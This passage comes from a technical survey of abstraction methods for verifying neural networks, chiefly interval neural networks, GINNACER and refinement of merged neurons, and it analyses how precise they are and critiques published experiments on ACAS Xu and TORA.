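| Interval biases, as in CORA | [0, 2], [0, 1], [0, 1] | [−2, 2] |

In the second example, an exact solver would also find 0 on the original network. So would a faster method that writes each neuron as a linear function of the input, because all three ReLUs are always active. The example therefore doesn't show that an INN is the best choice. An INN is worthwhile only if the original network is too large for an exact solver and faster methods are too imprecise.

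### When an exact solver gains nothing

An exact solver gives no tighter output bounds than interval arithmetic if every weight interval in the INN contains 0 and each input varies independently over a range of non-negative values. No upper weight is then negative, so all the merged neurons reach their highest values at the same time, when every input is at its highest and every weight and bias before the output layer is at its upper end. With the merged neurons at these values, an output is highest with its upper weights and bias and lowest with its lower ones, and interval arithmetic gives the same two numbers.

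By the earlier proof, interval bound propagation on the original network is then at least as precise as the exact solver on the INN. The same is true when each hidden layer has only one merged neuron, whatever the signs of the weights and inputs, because no relations between neurons are left to track.

Merging neurons at random tends to produce weight intervals that contain 0. If positive and negative weights are equally common and independent, the four weights between two pairs of neurons all have the same sign in one case out of eight. The 625 weights between two groups of 25 neurons practically never do. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal merged neurons at random in their experiments, with as few as two groups. For non-negative inputs, their MILP solver probably could not have computed tighter bounds than interval bound propagation on the coarsest of these networks.

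An INN therefore needs at least some connections whose weights all have the same sign. In the successful example, the merged neuron has weight 2 and h₃ has weight −1. Merging all three neurons mixed the signs and removed the advantage.

### Growth with depth

Each layer widens the intervals it receives, so the losses multiply. We can roughly estimate them for a network with 50 neurons per layer, no biases, and independent weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.

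Suppose every neuron in one layer lies between 0 and u. In interval bound propagation, the upper bound of a neuron in the next layer is u times the sum of its positive incoming weights. Half of the 50 incoming weights are positive, and these average ½, so their sum is 25 · ½ = 12.5 on average. The upper bound therefore grows by a factor of about 12.5 per layer.

If each layer is merged into a single neuron, the hull of the 2,500 weights between two layers is almost exactly [−1, 1], and multiplying it by the group size of 50 gives [−50, 50]. The upper bound then grows by a factor of 50 per layer, four times the factor in interval bound propagation. After six such layers, the upper bound has grown by a factor of about 16 billion in the INN and about 3.8 million in interval bound propagation, a ratio of about 4,000.

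Both figures are far above the network's normal growth. At a single input, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, so the typical size of a neuron's value (its root mean square) grows by a factor of only about 2.9 per layer, or about 580 over six layers.

Smaller groups help less than one might expect. With random groups of g neurons, each connection covers g² weights, and the average upper end of their hull, counting negative ones as 0, is

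1 − (2 / (g² + 1)) · (1 − 2^−(g² + 1)).

Multiplying this by 50 gives the growth per layer under interval arithmetic.

| Neurons per group | Merged neurons per layer | Growth per layer | Excess over interval bound propagation after six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 50 | 12.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 25 | 30.6 | about 220 times |
| 5 | 10 | 46.2 | about 2,500 times |
| 10 | 5 | 49.0 | about 3,600 times |
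| 25 | 2 | 49.8 | about 4,000 times |
| 50 | 1 | 50.0 | about 4,100 times |

Even merging neurons in random pairs, which only halves their number, makes the bound about 220 times as large. With groups of five or more, nearly every weight interval contains 0, so an exact solver would give almost the same figures for non-negative inputs.

Assuming evenly spread weights favours the INN in one respect, because its growth depends on the largest weight, while that of interval bound propagation depends on the average positive weight. If the weights instead follow a normal distribution, the largest of 2,500 is about nine times the average positive contribution. The gap between the two methods then grows about ninefold per layer, or by a factor of roughly half a million over six layers.

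Trained networks have structure that random weights lack, so grouping similar neurons should lose less precision than grouping at random. A few very large weights also make small groups more useful than in the table, because each large weight widens the interval on only one connection.

### Staying exact at one input

Manino and colleagues' method, GINNACER, is exact at one input that the user chooses, where an INN usually is not, and its bounds remain valid everywhere else. It uses the identity

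ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z.

If a neuron is active at the chosen input, GINNACER rewrites its ReLU(z) as z + ReLU(−z), where the new ReLU is inactive at that input. It keeps the linear term z separate for each neuron, with its original weights, and merges only the remaining ReLU terms. Each merged group has one shared ReLU as its upper bound and 0 as its lower bound. GINNACER allows a group only if the shared ReLU is inactive at the chosen input, so the upper and lower bounds are equal there.

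For the |x| network with the chosen input x = 1, the first hidden neuron becomes ReLU(−x) + x. The second is already ReLU(−x), so the two can share one ReLU. The true output is 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1. At x = 1, GINNACER gives exactly 1, whereas the INN gives [0, 2]. At x = −1, GINNACER gives [−1, 1].

Because of the restriction on groups, GINNACER can't remove as many ReLUs as an INN can. It also passes intervals from layer to layer, and by an induction like the one above, its ranges are never narrower than those from interval bound propagation on the original network. Manino and colleagues found GINNACER several orders of magnitude tighter than INNs, but they evaluated the INNs with interval arithmetic too, so their comparison doesn't show what an exact solver could achieve.

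### Error bounds

There appears to be no published bound on how much wider an INN's output range can be than the original network's, but a crude one is easy to derive. However the neurons are grouped, the absolute values of the scaled weights into a merged neuron sum to at most the number of original neurons in the previous layer times the largest absolute weight. Without biases, no output of the INN can therefore exceed the largest absolute input times the product of these bounds over all layers.

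This bound can't be improved without knowing more about the weights. In the earlier example with the outgoing weights 100 and −100, the first layer contributes a factor of 1 · 1 and the second a factor of 2 · 100, so the bound for the input 1 is 200. The INN reaches this bound, while the original network outputs 0.

Prabhakar's error bound for merged networks with ordinary weights is the closest published result. The bound grows by a factor of 2m per layer, where m is again the width of a layer times its largest weight. The printed theorem has 2/m instead of 2m in the power, which contradicts its proof and would make the bound negative for m = 50.

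The factor 2 is also unnecessary. The proof doubles the error at every layer to limit how far apart two neurons in the same group can be, because its one-layer lemma assumes such a limit. But the lemma's proof uses only the distance between each neuron and the merged one. Without the doubling, the error grows by a factor of m per layer. For seven layers with m = 50, this reduces the bound from about 10¹² · b to about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ · b, provided b uses a valid limit on the neurons' values in both networks. This factor of 50 per layer matches the estimate for INNs.

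Computing the error for a particular pair of networks can give a much smaller number. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) combines a large and a small network into one that outputs the difference between their outputs, and computes the combined network's reachable set. The method requires both networks to have the same number of inputs, and the large one to have at least as many hidden layers as the small one. Applying it to an INN would need a solver that accepts interval weights. The combined network would also contain every neuron of the original, so the calculation would be at least as large as the one merging was meant to avoid.

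## Experiments on how far to merge and which neurons to merge

The calculations above use random weights or networks with a handful of neurons, so we need experiments to measure how much precision merging loses in trained networks. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal ran such an experiment on ACAS Xu in 2019, merging neurons at random. Other methods choose the neurons more carefully or use fewer intervals.

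### Random merging on ACAS Xu

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal took one ACAS Xu network and merged its neurons into 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 "abstract nodes". These numbers must be per hidden layer, since six hidden layers need at least six neurons. For each size they drew 30 random partitions, computed the output ranges with their MILP encoding and the solver Gurobi, and recorded the average, lowest and highest results. They report similar behaviour on several other ACAS Xu networks.

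The sizes follow from the network's shape:

| Merged neurons per hidden layer | Average group size | Hidden neurons | Connections | 0-or-1 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 12 | 40 | 17 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 24 | 120 | 29 |
| 8 | 6.3 | 48 | 400 | 53 |
| 16 | 3.1 | 96 | 1,440 | 101 |
| 32 | 1.6 | 192 | 5,440 | 197 |
| 50 (no merging) | 1 | 300 | 13,000 | 305 |

Gurobi took up most of the running time. The time to build the INN and write its constraints rose gradually with size, but the solving time rose steeply beyond a certain point, and Gurobi never returned a result on the unmerged network. The paper describes the solving time as directly proportional to the number of merged neurons, which contradicts this steep rise. The steep rise is more plausible, because each extra 0-or-1 variable can double the number of cases.

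The upper bound on the output fell as the INN got larger, mostly in the first few steps. The bound also depended on the partition. With two merged neurons per layer, the worst of the 30 partitions gave an upper bound about twice as high as the best.

A factor of 2 is a small difference here, because bounds multiply from layer to layer. ACAS Xu has seven layers of weights, so a difference of about 10% per layer is enough to produce it. For random weights and groups this large, the estimated total excess over interval bound propagation is in the thousands, and picking the best of 30 random partitions would barely reduce it. But 30 is a tiny sample of the roughly 5.6 × 10¹⁴ ways to divide 50 neurons into two groups, or the roughly 3 × 10⁸⁸ ways to do it in all six layers, so a deliberate choice might do much better than any partition in the experiment.

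### A lower bound that is always 0

The lower bound was 0 in every run, which is almost uninformative. The networks in the paper apply a ReLU to their outputs, so 0 is a valid lower bound without any calculation.

The solver returns 0 whenever an output neuron's weighted sum in the INN can be zero or negative, which is nearly always the case after random merging. With two groups of 25 neurons, each connection to an output covers 25 weights. Some of these are almost certain to be negative, so the merged interval extends below 0 and a large merged value can lower the sum. The result would be 0 whether the original network's lowest output was 0 or 300, and whether the INN's weighted sum could fall to −10 or −10 million, so the ReLU hides the imprecision below 0.

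Applying a ReLU to the output layer also changes the network. Manino and colleagues list the ACAS Xu output layer as having no ReLU, so its scores can be negative. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score, and a ReLU would turn scores of −1 and −5 into a tie at 0. The ReLU is easy to drop from the MILP encoding because the output then only has to lie between the lowest and highest weighted sums, which needs no 0-or-1 variable.

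### What the experiment leaves out

The upper bounds can't be compared with the true maximum, because Gurobi didn't finish on the original network. The highest output over many sampled inputs would have given a lower bound on the true maximum, and interval bound propagation on the original network would have given an upper bound. Both take little compute. If the INN's bound was above the one from interval propagation, merging gave a worse bound than was available without it. As explained above, this is likely for the coarsest INNs if the inputs are non-negative.

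The paper doesn't state the input set either, so a reader can't tell whether the reported ranges are valid. Two of the five ACAS Xu inputs are angles, which can be negative, and the MILP encoding can give wrong answers for negative inputs.

The NeurIPS reviewers of Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's paper also found the experiment limited. One wrote that it was "impossible to evaluate the usefulness of the proposed method" because the experiment covered a single toy network and made no comparison with other methods. Another wanted it to test several partitioning schemes and report timings for each. A third, who strongly favoured accepting the paper, asked about the method's limits on networks of realistic size.

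The authors replied that the field was young and had few benchmarks, and that their method was meant to be combined with other verifiers. They also argued that the experiment did contain a comparison, because merging plus MILP finished where MILP alone did not. But this compares only running times. MILP alone would give the exact range if it finished, whereas the merged network gives a wider one. Interval bound propagation also finishes, in a fraction of a millisecond. The authors said the random partitions showed that better strategies were needed, and left those for later.

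### What makes two neurons good to merge

A small calculation shows what a better strategy has to look for. Suppose two neurons have the values v₁ ≤ v₂ and non-negative outgoing weights w₁ and w₂ to some target. Together they contribute w₁v₁ + w₂v₂. After merging, the INN allows any contribution from

2 · min(w₁, w₂) · v₁ to 2 · max(w₁, w₂) · v₂.

If the values and weights are all nonzero, this interval shrinks to a single number only if the two values are equal and the two weights are equal. The neurons therefore need similar incoming weights and biases, so that their values stay close, and similar outgoing weights, so that the hull is narrow.

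If two neurons h₁ = x and h₂ = 1.1x have outgoing weights 1 and 3, they contribute 1 + 3.3 = 4.3 at x = 1. Merging them in the INN widens this to the interval [2, 6.6]. The neurons' values are nearly the same, but the interval is wide because their outgoing weights differ.

Searching for similar neurons to merge gains little unless training has made some of them alike. For example, a layer of 50 neurons with 50 random incoming weights each has 1,225 pairs, but the Euclidean distance between the incoming weights of the most similar pair is only about a quarter smaller than for a typical pair.

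The soundness theorem holds for every partition of the neurons, so one can choose the partition using rules that have no guarantees, such as similarity on sample data.

*DeepAbstract* (2020) uses data in this way, clustering neurons by their behaviour in experiments, though its reduced networks aren't INNs. It gives error bounds for ReLU networks. It reports that larger networks shrink by a larger proportion while keeping almost the same accuracy, and that verification times for some networks fell from thousands of seconds to hundreds. In other cases, existing tools ran out of time on the original network but verified the reduced one. However, accuracy is measured on typical inputs, and a safety proof has to cover untypical ones too. A proof about the reduced network applies to the original only if it accounts for the error bound.

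Choosing which INN neurons to merge by their similar behaviour on data would account for their incoming weights but not their outgoing weights. The neurons x and 1.1x in the example would behave almost identically on any data set, yet merging them would widen the result from 4.3 to [2, 6.6].

### Adding up the outgoing weights

This dependence on the outgoing weights comes from multiplying a hull by the group size. Some constructions add up the outgoing weights instead.

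In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) build a small network with ordinary weights, so existing verifiers can analyse it. According to Manino and colleagues, the method first splits each neuron into up to four copies, depending on whether the copy serves an upper or lower bound and whether its outgoing weights are positive or negative. It then merges copies of the same type and takes the largest or smallest of their incoming weights and biases.

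In the example, the merged neuron is 1.1x for the upper bound and x for the lower bound. Both original neurons lie between these values and both outgoing weights are positive, so their total contribution lies between (1 + 3) · x and (1 + 3) · 1.1x, which is [4, 4.4] at x = 1. Only the incoming weights need to be similar now, not the outgoing weights.

Elboher and colleagues choose neurons by their incoming weights. A greedy procedure compares all pairs in a layer, merges the pair that causes the smallest error, and repeats. Copying neurons before merging can grow a hidden layer of ACAS Xu from 50 neurons to 200, so the method has to merge many of them just to get back to the original size.

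A group at the ESTAS laboratory in Lille has worked on abstraction with interval weights, first in *Interval Weight-Based Abstraction for Neural Network Verification* (Boudardara, Boussif and colleagues, 2022) and then in *A Sound Abstraction Method Towards Efficient Neural Networks Verification* (Boudardara, Boussif and Ghazel, 2023). *Safety verification of AI models and other AI works at ESTAS lab* (Meyer, 2024) outlines a rule for merging neurons whose activation function is increasing and odd, such as tanh. The incoming weights become intervals, and each outgoing weight becomes the sum of the absolute values of the original outgoing weights.

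The slides don't derive the rule, but we can reconstruct the reasoning. For an odd function, −σ(z) = σ(−z), so we can make a negative outgoing weight positive if we also flip the signs of the neuron's incoming weights and bias. The group's contribution is then a sum of values with positive weights, which equals the total weight times their weighted average. Since tanh is continuous, the merged neuron can produce that average with incoming weights from the interval. This works for negative values too, so the rule avoids the sign condition that rules out tanh in the 2019 construction.

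But the required average depends on the target neuron. In the three-output network from earlier, with tanh in its hidden layer, the input 1 gives hidden values of about 0.76 and −0.76 and outputs of 0, 0.76 and −0.76. Meyer's rule gives the merged neuron an incoming weight of [−1, 1] and outgoing weights of 2, 1 and 1. If h is its value, the outputs are 2h, h and h. The merged network can produce each original output separately, with h equal to 0, 0.76 and −0.76 respectively, but it can't produce all three together because its second and third outputs are always equal.

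An exact solver that treats h as a single variable would therefore be unsound here. Interval arithmetic is still sound because it ignores that the outputs share the same h. It gives about [−1.52, 1.52] for the first output and [−0.76, 0.76] for the other two. But the induction from the previous section also applies to this rule, so interval arithmetic on the merged network can't give narrower ranges than interval arithmetic on the original. To improve on those ranges, a solver would have to track relations between neurons while giving each outgoing connection its own copy of h.

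Meyer gives no measurements and lists combining the interval network with reachability analysis as a future direction.

### Valid everywhere or only on one input set

An INN made by the 2019 rule is valid for every input the original network can receive. Manino and colleagues call this a global abstraction. A local abstraction, such as CORA's merging with interval biases, is valid only for the input set it was built for.

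The example with h₁ = x and h₂ = 1.1x shows the difference. For inputs from 0 to 1, CORA's merging bounds the two neurons by [0, 1] and [0, 1.1] and adds 1 · [0, 1] + 3 · [0, 1.1] = [0, 4.3] to the target's bias.

| Construction | Contribution at x = 1 | For x in [0, 1] | For x in [0.9, 1] | At x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value or range | 4.3 | [0, 4.3] | [3.87, 4.3] | 8.6 |
| INN, 2019 rule | [2, 6.6] | [0, 6.6] | [1.8, 6.6] | [4, 13.2] |
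| Summed outgoing weights | [4, 4.4] | [0, 4.4] | [3.6, 4.4] | [8, 8.8] |
| Interval biases, built for [0, 1] | [0, 4.3] | [0, 4.3] | [0, 4.3] | not valid |
| Interval biases, rebuilt for each set | 4.3 | [0, 4.3] | [3.87, 4.3] | 8.6 |

The local abstraction is exact in every column if it is rebuilt for that column's inputs. Without rebuilding, it becomes useless on narrower input sets and wrong outside the set it was built for. The global abstractions need no rebuilding, but they keep part of their width however narrow the input set becomes. The example favors interval biases because both neurons increase with x and both outgoing weights are positive, so losing the connection to x does not widen the bounds. With outgoing weights of 3 and −3, the true contribution for x in [0, 1] would be −0.3x, which lies between −0.3 and 0, whereas interval biases would give [−3.3, 3].

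A local method can also remove more neurons when the input set is small. A ReLU that stays inactive throughout the set always outputs 0, so removing it doesn't change the network's outputs on that set. Very few neurons stay inactive for every possible input, but many may do so for small changes to a single image.

A global abstraction is useful because many proofs can share it, which avoids rebuilding it for each one. The bounds for CORA's merging come from interval arithmetic, which takes about as much computation as two runs of the network, so reuse would save little at this stage. It would save more if the partition took a long time to find, as with a greedy search over all pairs of neurons.

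### How GINNACER chooses its groups

GINNACER, a global method, rewrites the ReLUs as described earlier, then lets a group of neurons share one ReLU only if that ReLU is inactive at the chosen input, the centre. The shared ReLU takes the largest weight in the group for each incoming connection, and the largest bias, so for non-negative incoming values its weighted sum is at least as large as any in the group.

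Two inactive neurons can fail this test. Suppose their weighted sums are a − 2b and b − 2a, and a and b are both 1 at the centre. Both sums are then −1. The larger weight is 1 for both a and b, so the shared sum is a + b = 2, and the neurons have to stay separate.

Manino and colleagues' algorithm goes through the pairs of neurons in order and merges each pair that passes the test, rather than searching for the best partition. The result therefore depends on how the neurons are numbered. The algorithm needs at most 1,225 tests for a layer of 50 neurons and about 10.6 million for a layer of 4,608, the widest in their experiments.

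The construction requires non-negative values, so Manino and colleagues handle negative network inputs by adding a layer in front that splits each input x into ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The original first layer then applies its old weight to ReLU(x) and the negated weight to ReLU(−x).

They apply the same step to INNs, where it also repairs the MILP encoding and gives more precise results than shifting the inputs. For each input, only one of the two new values can be non-zero. On the |x| network, the merged neuron gets the weight [−1, 1] from both, so at x = 1 the output range is [0, 2], which is correct, whereas the shift allows outputs up to 6. The extra layer has ordinary weights, so the encoding handles it exactly. For ACAS Xu, the step adds ten 0-or-1 variables, whereas splitting the input set by sign would create up to 32 separate problems. For an image classifier with thousands of inputs,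 it would add thousands of variables, but it usually isn't needed there because pixel values are usually non-negative.

### GINNACER against earlier methods

The comparison covers four kinds of network: ACAS Xu, a handwritten-digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons, a 1,032-neuron autoencoder that detects machine faults from sound, and the last 16 layers of a convolutional network that recognises people in photographs. These 16 layers contain about 61,000 ReLUs, some 200 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

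Manino and colleagues chose a centre for each network and sampled 10,000 inputs at each of a series of distances from it. At each distance, they recorded the widest output interval that each method produced. The global baselines were INNs with randomly merged pairs and the 2019 method of Elboher and colleagues. Both had as many neurons per layer as GINNACER had ReLUs, or the next possible number above that. The local baseline was FastLin, which bounds each ReLU between two straight lines. They recomputed it for every distance.

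Both global baselines gave extremely wide intervals. GINNACER's were several orders of magnitude tighter, even far from the centre. Overall, GINNACER was about as tight as FastLin, and it was tighter close to the centre, but FastLin was the tightest on the large convolutional network at large distances.

Part of this advantage follows from the construction, because GINNACER's bounds are exact at the centre and wherever else all the shared ReLUs remain inactive. On the |x| network with the centre at 1, they are exact for every positive x. For negative x, the output interval is [x, −x], which is as wide as the INN's [0, −2x].

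Apart from its use of interval arithmetic, the test may also understate what INNs can do because networks with the same number of ReLUs can differ in size. GINNACER keeps a separate linear term, with the original weights, for each neuron that is active at the centre, while an INN with the same number of ReLUs has discarded that information.

The other reason concerns the order of merging. Manino and colleagues merge one random pair at a time, and they don't say whether their code keeps track of group sizes. If the code applies the printed 2019 rule at each step, it has the problem with merging in stages described earlier, and each neuron added to a group doubles the upper end. For outgoing weights of 1, a group of ten would end up with an upper end of 2⁹ = 512 instead of 10. This could account for a large part of a gap of several orders of magnitude, especially over several layers. Repeating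 the test with groups merged in one step would show whether it does.

### Smaller networks that run more slowly

Merging did not make the networks faster to run. Manino and colleagues measured these average times for one input, in milliseconds:

| Network | Original | GINNACER | FastLin | INN | Elboher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4.8 | 20.7 | 16.5 | 66.6 | 29.4 |
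| Machine sounds | 5.5 | 26.9 | 14.6 | 58.5 | 31.0 |
| People in photographs | 12.5 | 13.7 | 52.3 | 246 | 1,270 |

Every abstraction was slower than the original, and the INN of the photograph network took about 20 times as long. These times come from the same noisy measurements and unoptimised code as the ACAS Xu times given earlier.

A further reason may apply to the photograph network. In a convolutional layer, each neuron connects to only a few others, so most weights are 0 and the program can skip them. A connection between two merged groups can be skipped only if every weight between them is 0. Random merging therefore leaves few connections to skip, so the merged network has fewer neurons but far denser connections.

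FastLin was the quickest to build, since it treats each neuron separately. Among the global methods, random merging was the fastest and GINNACER generally came second. The greedy search of Elboher and colleagues became slow in wide layers. A thorough search for the best pairs takes longest on the networks that most need merging, which are those too large for an exact solver.

### How many ReLUs can go

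GINNACER's test limits how many ReLUs it can remove. In a demonstration with one input and two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, GINNACER reduced the first layer to 9 ReLUs but the second only to 55. In the larger networks, the share of ReLUs that remained varied widely with the architecture, the layer and the centre, and Manino and colleagues found it hard to identify a general pattern.

The number of incoming connections probably affects how often pairs pass. Suppose a layer has 50 inputs that all equal 1 at the centre, with random weights between −1 and 1. A neuron's weighted sum then typically has a magnitude of about 4, and GINNACER's rewriting makes it negative. But the shared ReLU uses the larger of two weights for every connection, which is ⅓ on average. Even after the rewriting, the shared sum comes to about 13, so it is almost never negative and random pairs almost never pass. With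 only one or two incoming connections, many pairs pass. This matches the demonstration, where the first layer receives a single input and the second receives 64.

The wide layers of the photograph network lost a larger share of their ReLUs. Manino and colleagues suggest that sparse connections make these layers easier to compress, but sparsity can't be the whole explanation. If two neurons have no inputs in common, the larger of their two weights on every connection is at least 0, so the shared sum can be negative only if both biases are negative enough. Inputs that are 0 at the centre would help, since their weights add nothing to the sum there.

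Manino and colleagues also tried leaving the first layer, or the first several, unmerged and applying GINNACER to the rest. The fewer layers they merged, the narrower the output intervals were, apart from a few exceptions that they attribute to random sampling. Leaving early layers unmerged makes sense because any interval width that arises there passes through all the later layers and usually grows. But they never tried leaving the last layers unmerged instead, so the experiment can't show whether the intervals narrowed because the early layers were unmerged or because fewer layers were merged in total.

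## Refinement by splitting merged neurons

If an INN's output range is too wide for a proof, one can refine the INN by splitting some of its merged neurons into smaller groups, then analyse the larger INN. Refinement makes sense only if splitting reliably narrows the range. It does under the 2019 merging rule, as long as one reapplies the rule to the original network after each split.

### Why splitting never widens the range

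Suppose we split a merged neuron A into two smaller groups, A₁ and A₂. For any input, every output the finer INN can produce is also a possible output of the coarser INN.

To see why, let a₁ and a₂ be the values of the two new neurons. Together they contribute

|A₁| · w₁ · a₁ + |A₂| · w₂ · a₂

to a target neuron, where w₁ and w₂ come from the unscaled hulls of the two groups. In the coarser INN, give A the average of a₁ and a₂, weighted by group size. To make the same contribution, A needs a weight of |A| times some average of w₁ and w₂, in which each weight counts in proportion to its group's share of the total value. Hidden values are never negative, so neither are the shares, and the average lies between w₁ and w₂. The hull for the whole group contains it. This is the averaging lemma again, with groups in place of single neurons.

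A can also reach the required value. Its incoming hulls contain those of A₁ and A₂, so its weights can be any mixture of theirs, and since ReLU is continuous, its output can take every value between a₁ and a₂. The rest of the network then receives the same sums as before. A finer partition is a series of such splits, so the same argument applies. As with soundness, the activation function must be continuous, and its outputs must not include both positive and negative values.

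When every group contains one neuron, each hull is a single number and each scaling factor is 1, so the INN is the original network. Enough splitting therefore always recovers full precision, but in the worst case the INN becomes as large as the original network.

Refinement can progress unevenly. One example is a network with one input x, four hidden neurons that all equal x, and outgoing weights of 1, 1, 1 and 10. It outputs 13 when x = 1.

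| Groups, by outgoing weight | Hidden neurons in the INN | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 1, 1, 10} | 1 | [4, 40] |
| {1, 1}, {1, 10} | 2 | [4, 22] |
| {1}, {1}, {1, 10} | 3 | [4, 22] |
| {1, 1, 1}, {10} | 2 | 13 |
| {1}, {1}, {1}, {10} | 4 | 13 |

Separating the neuron with weight 10 makes the INN exact in one step. Separating two of the identical neurons from each other gains nothing.

Bounds from interval arithmetic narrow in the same way, by the induction used earlier to compare an INN with its original network. Many verifiers instead refine by splitting the input set into pieces and analysing each piece separately, as Meyer outlines. For an INN, this can't replace splitting neurons, because the output interval usually has some width even at a single input.

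### How the order of merging interferes

The refinement guarantee can fail if one builds the coarse INN in stages, as the four-neuron network shows. The earlier example of merging three neurons in stages showed only a loss of precision.

Merging the three neurons with weight 1 first gives an exact weight of 3. Merging the result with the remaining neuron then gives 2 · [3, 10] = [6, 20], because the 2019 rule uses a count of two neurons. This interval is sound, and narrower than the [4, 40] from merging all four at once. Refining the INN into the groups {1, 1} and {1, 10} changes the output interval to [4, 22], so the refined INN is less precise at both ends.

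For INNs built in stages, the only safe refinement is to undo the most recent merge, since each merge over-approximates the network it started from. The order makes no difference if the groups merged at each stage are the same size. Merging k groups of m neurons and then merging the k results multiplies the hull by m and then by k, which is the same as multiplying it by km in a single merge.

Lal and Prabhakar consider the 2019 rule unsuitable for refinement because of this dependence on order. Their version removes the dependence by using neuron counts, which they call annotations. Taking the hull of several hulls gives the hull of all the original weights, and adding the counts gives the total count, so the INN depends only on the final grouping. But both rules give the same result when applied once to an ordinary network, so a program that stores the original network and the current grouping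 can recompute the affected weights after each split without annotations.

Annotations make the result unique but not always narrower. For the four-neuron network, they give [4, 40] in any order, while merging in stages under the 2019 rule gave [6, 20].

### ACAS Xu with groups of eight, four and two

Lal and Prabhakar tested refinement on four ACAS Xu networks. They started with groups of about eight neurons, then used groups of four, and finally pairs. For each INN, they computed the range of the score for "clear of conflict", the advisory to continue on the current course.

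| Neurons per group | Upper bound, network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 s |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10¹³ | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 4.2 × 10¹³ | 4.6 × 10¹² | 2.0 s |
| 2 | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 3.0 × 10¹¹ | 3.9 × 10¹⁰ | 3.7 to 5.6 s |

The goal is to prove that this score stays below 10¹². Only the INNs with pairs are precise enough to do this, and they work for all four networks.

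The limit of 10¹² makes this property much easier to prove than the one it is based on. In the benchmark of Katz and colleagues, the score must not exceed 1,500 when the intruder is distant and much slower. The limit of 10¹² is about 670 million times as high, and the best bound in the table is 26 million times as high. Refinement narrows the range in this experiment, but these INNs are still far too imprecise to prove the original property.

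Halving the group size from eight neurons to four lowered the bounds by a factor of 26 to 39, and halving it again lowered them by a factor of 67 to 235. The earlier estimate for evenly spread random weights would predict factors of only about 2 and 9 over six layers. A few very large weights in the trained networks could explain the difference, since each large weight affects fewer connections when the groups are smaller.

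The decisive row, for neurons merged in pairs, is also the least reliable. The bounds come from the upper network, which can underestimate the highest output when a weight interval is entirely negative, and such intervals are more likely with pairs than with larger groups. The paper also gives no range or running time for the unmerged networks, so it's unclear how much time merging saved.

### A controller in a loop

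The second test, TORA, is a cart with a spinning weight on it, controlled by a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. At each step the network computes a control input from four state variables, and this input becomes the new value of x₄. Lal and Prabhakar merged each hidden layer into 7 neurons, or 13 in the refined version. The table gives the range of x₄ and the average computing time per step.

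| Steps | Original network | 7 neurons per layer | 13 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [2.64, 2.84], 13.7 s | [6.0, 3.1 × 10⁷], 0.1 s | [5.0, 6.8 × 10⁶], 0.2 s |
| 4 | [3.25, 3.38], 19.7 s | [0, 2.3 × 10¹⁴], 0.5 s | [0, 1.1 × 10¹³], 2.2 s |
| 6 | [2.80, 2.94], 16.9 s | [0, 1.7 × 10²¹], 1.0 s | [0, 1.7 × 10¹⁹], 3.4 s |
| 8 | [3.64, 2.84], 14.3 s | [0, 7.8 × 10²⁰], 1.5 s | [0, 1.2 × 10¹⁸], 4.2 s |

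The original range after eight steps is shown here as published. Its lower end is above its upper end, so at least one of the two numbers is wrong.

In the row for two steps, neither merged range overlaps the original one. This is the more serious error noted earlier, and a sound method can't produce it. The refined range should also lie inside the coarse one if the 13 groups subdivide the 7, but it starts lower. The lower-network method can overestimate the lowest output, which would explain both discrepancies.

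Where the printed endpoints make sense, the remaining merged ranges contain the original ones, but they are too wide to be useful. After two steps the coarse upper bound is about 11 million times the true one, and the loop feeds this excess back into the network at every further step. Refining from 7 to 13 neurons lowers the bound by a factor of about 5 after two steps and about 600 after eight, when it is still above 10¹⁸. The original network took less than 20 seconds per step and gave ranges at most 0.2 wide for the first six steps, so there was little reason to merge its neurons.

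Lal and Prabhakar conclude that success depends heavily on which abstraction is used. They leave finding a good one systematically to future work and suggest counterexample-guided refinement.

### Using spurious counterexamples to choose the split

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues described this idea for verifying hardware and software models in 2000, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*. For a merged network, the procedure is a loop:

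1. Analyse the merged network. If it is safe, the original is safe too, and the proof is complete.
2. Otherwise, take the input at which the merged network violates the property and run the original network on it.
3. If the original also violates the property, the violation is real.
4. If not, the counterexample is spurious. Use it to choose a merged neuron to split, and start again.

Checking a counterexample takes one run of the original network, so the repeated analysis takes nearly all the computation. The loop always ends if each analysis does, because there are only finitely many neurons to split, but it can take many rounds. For example, merging the 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network into two per hidden layer leaves 12, so separating one original neuron at a time could take 288 rounds to restore all 300.

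The choice in the last step determines how soon the loop ends. In an earlier example, the hidden neurons are h₁ = x, h₂ = x and h₃ = 2x, and the output h₁ + h₂ − h₃ is always 0. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1 for x from 0 to 1. Merging all three neurons gives an output range of [−6, 6], and the solver reports an output of 6 at x = 1. The original network outputs 0 there, so the counterexample is spurious. If we separate h₃, the INN becomes exact and the proof succeeds. If we separate h₁ instead, h₂ and h₃ stay merged with an incoming weight of [1, 2] and an outgoing weight of [−2, 2], and the output at x = 1 can still be anything from −3 to 5.

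Clarke and colleagues' method suggests how to choose the neuron to split. It follows the abstract counterexample step by step, finds the shortest initial part that no real execution matches, and splits the last abstract state in that part. In a network, we would look for the first layer where the INN's values fall outside the range of the original values. In the example, the solver gives the merged neuron the value 2, which is within the range of its group's original values (1, 1 and 2). The mismatch appears only at the output, where the solver used the weight 3 · 1, as if all three outgoing weights were 1. The neuron to separate is therefore h₃, whose outgoing weight is −1.

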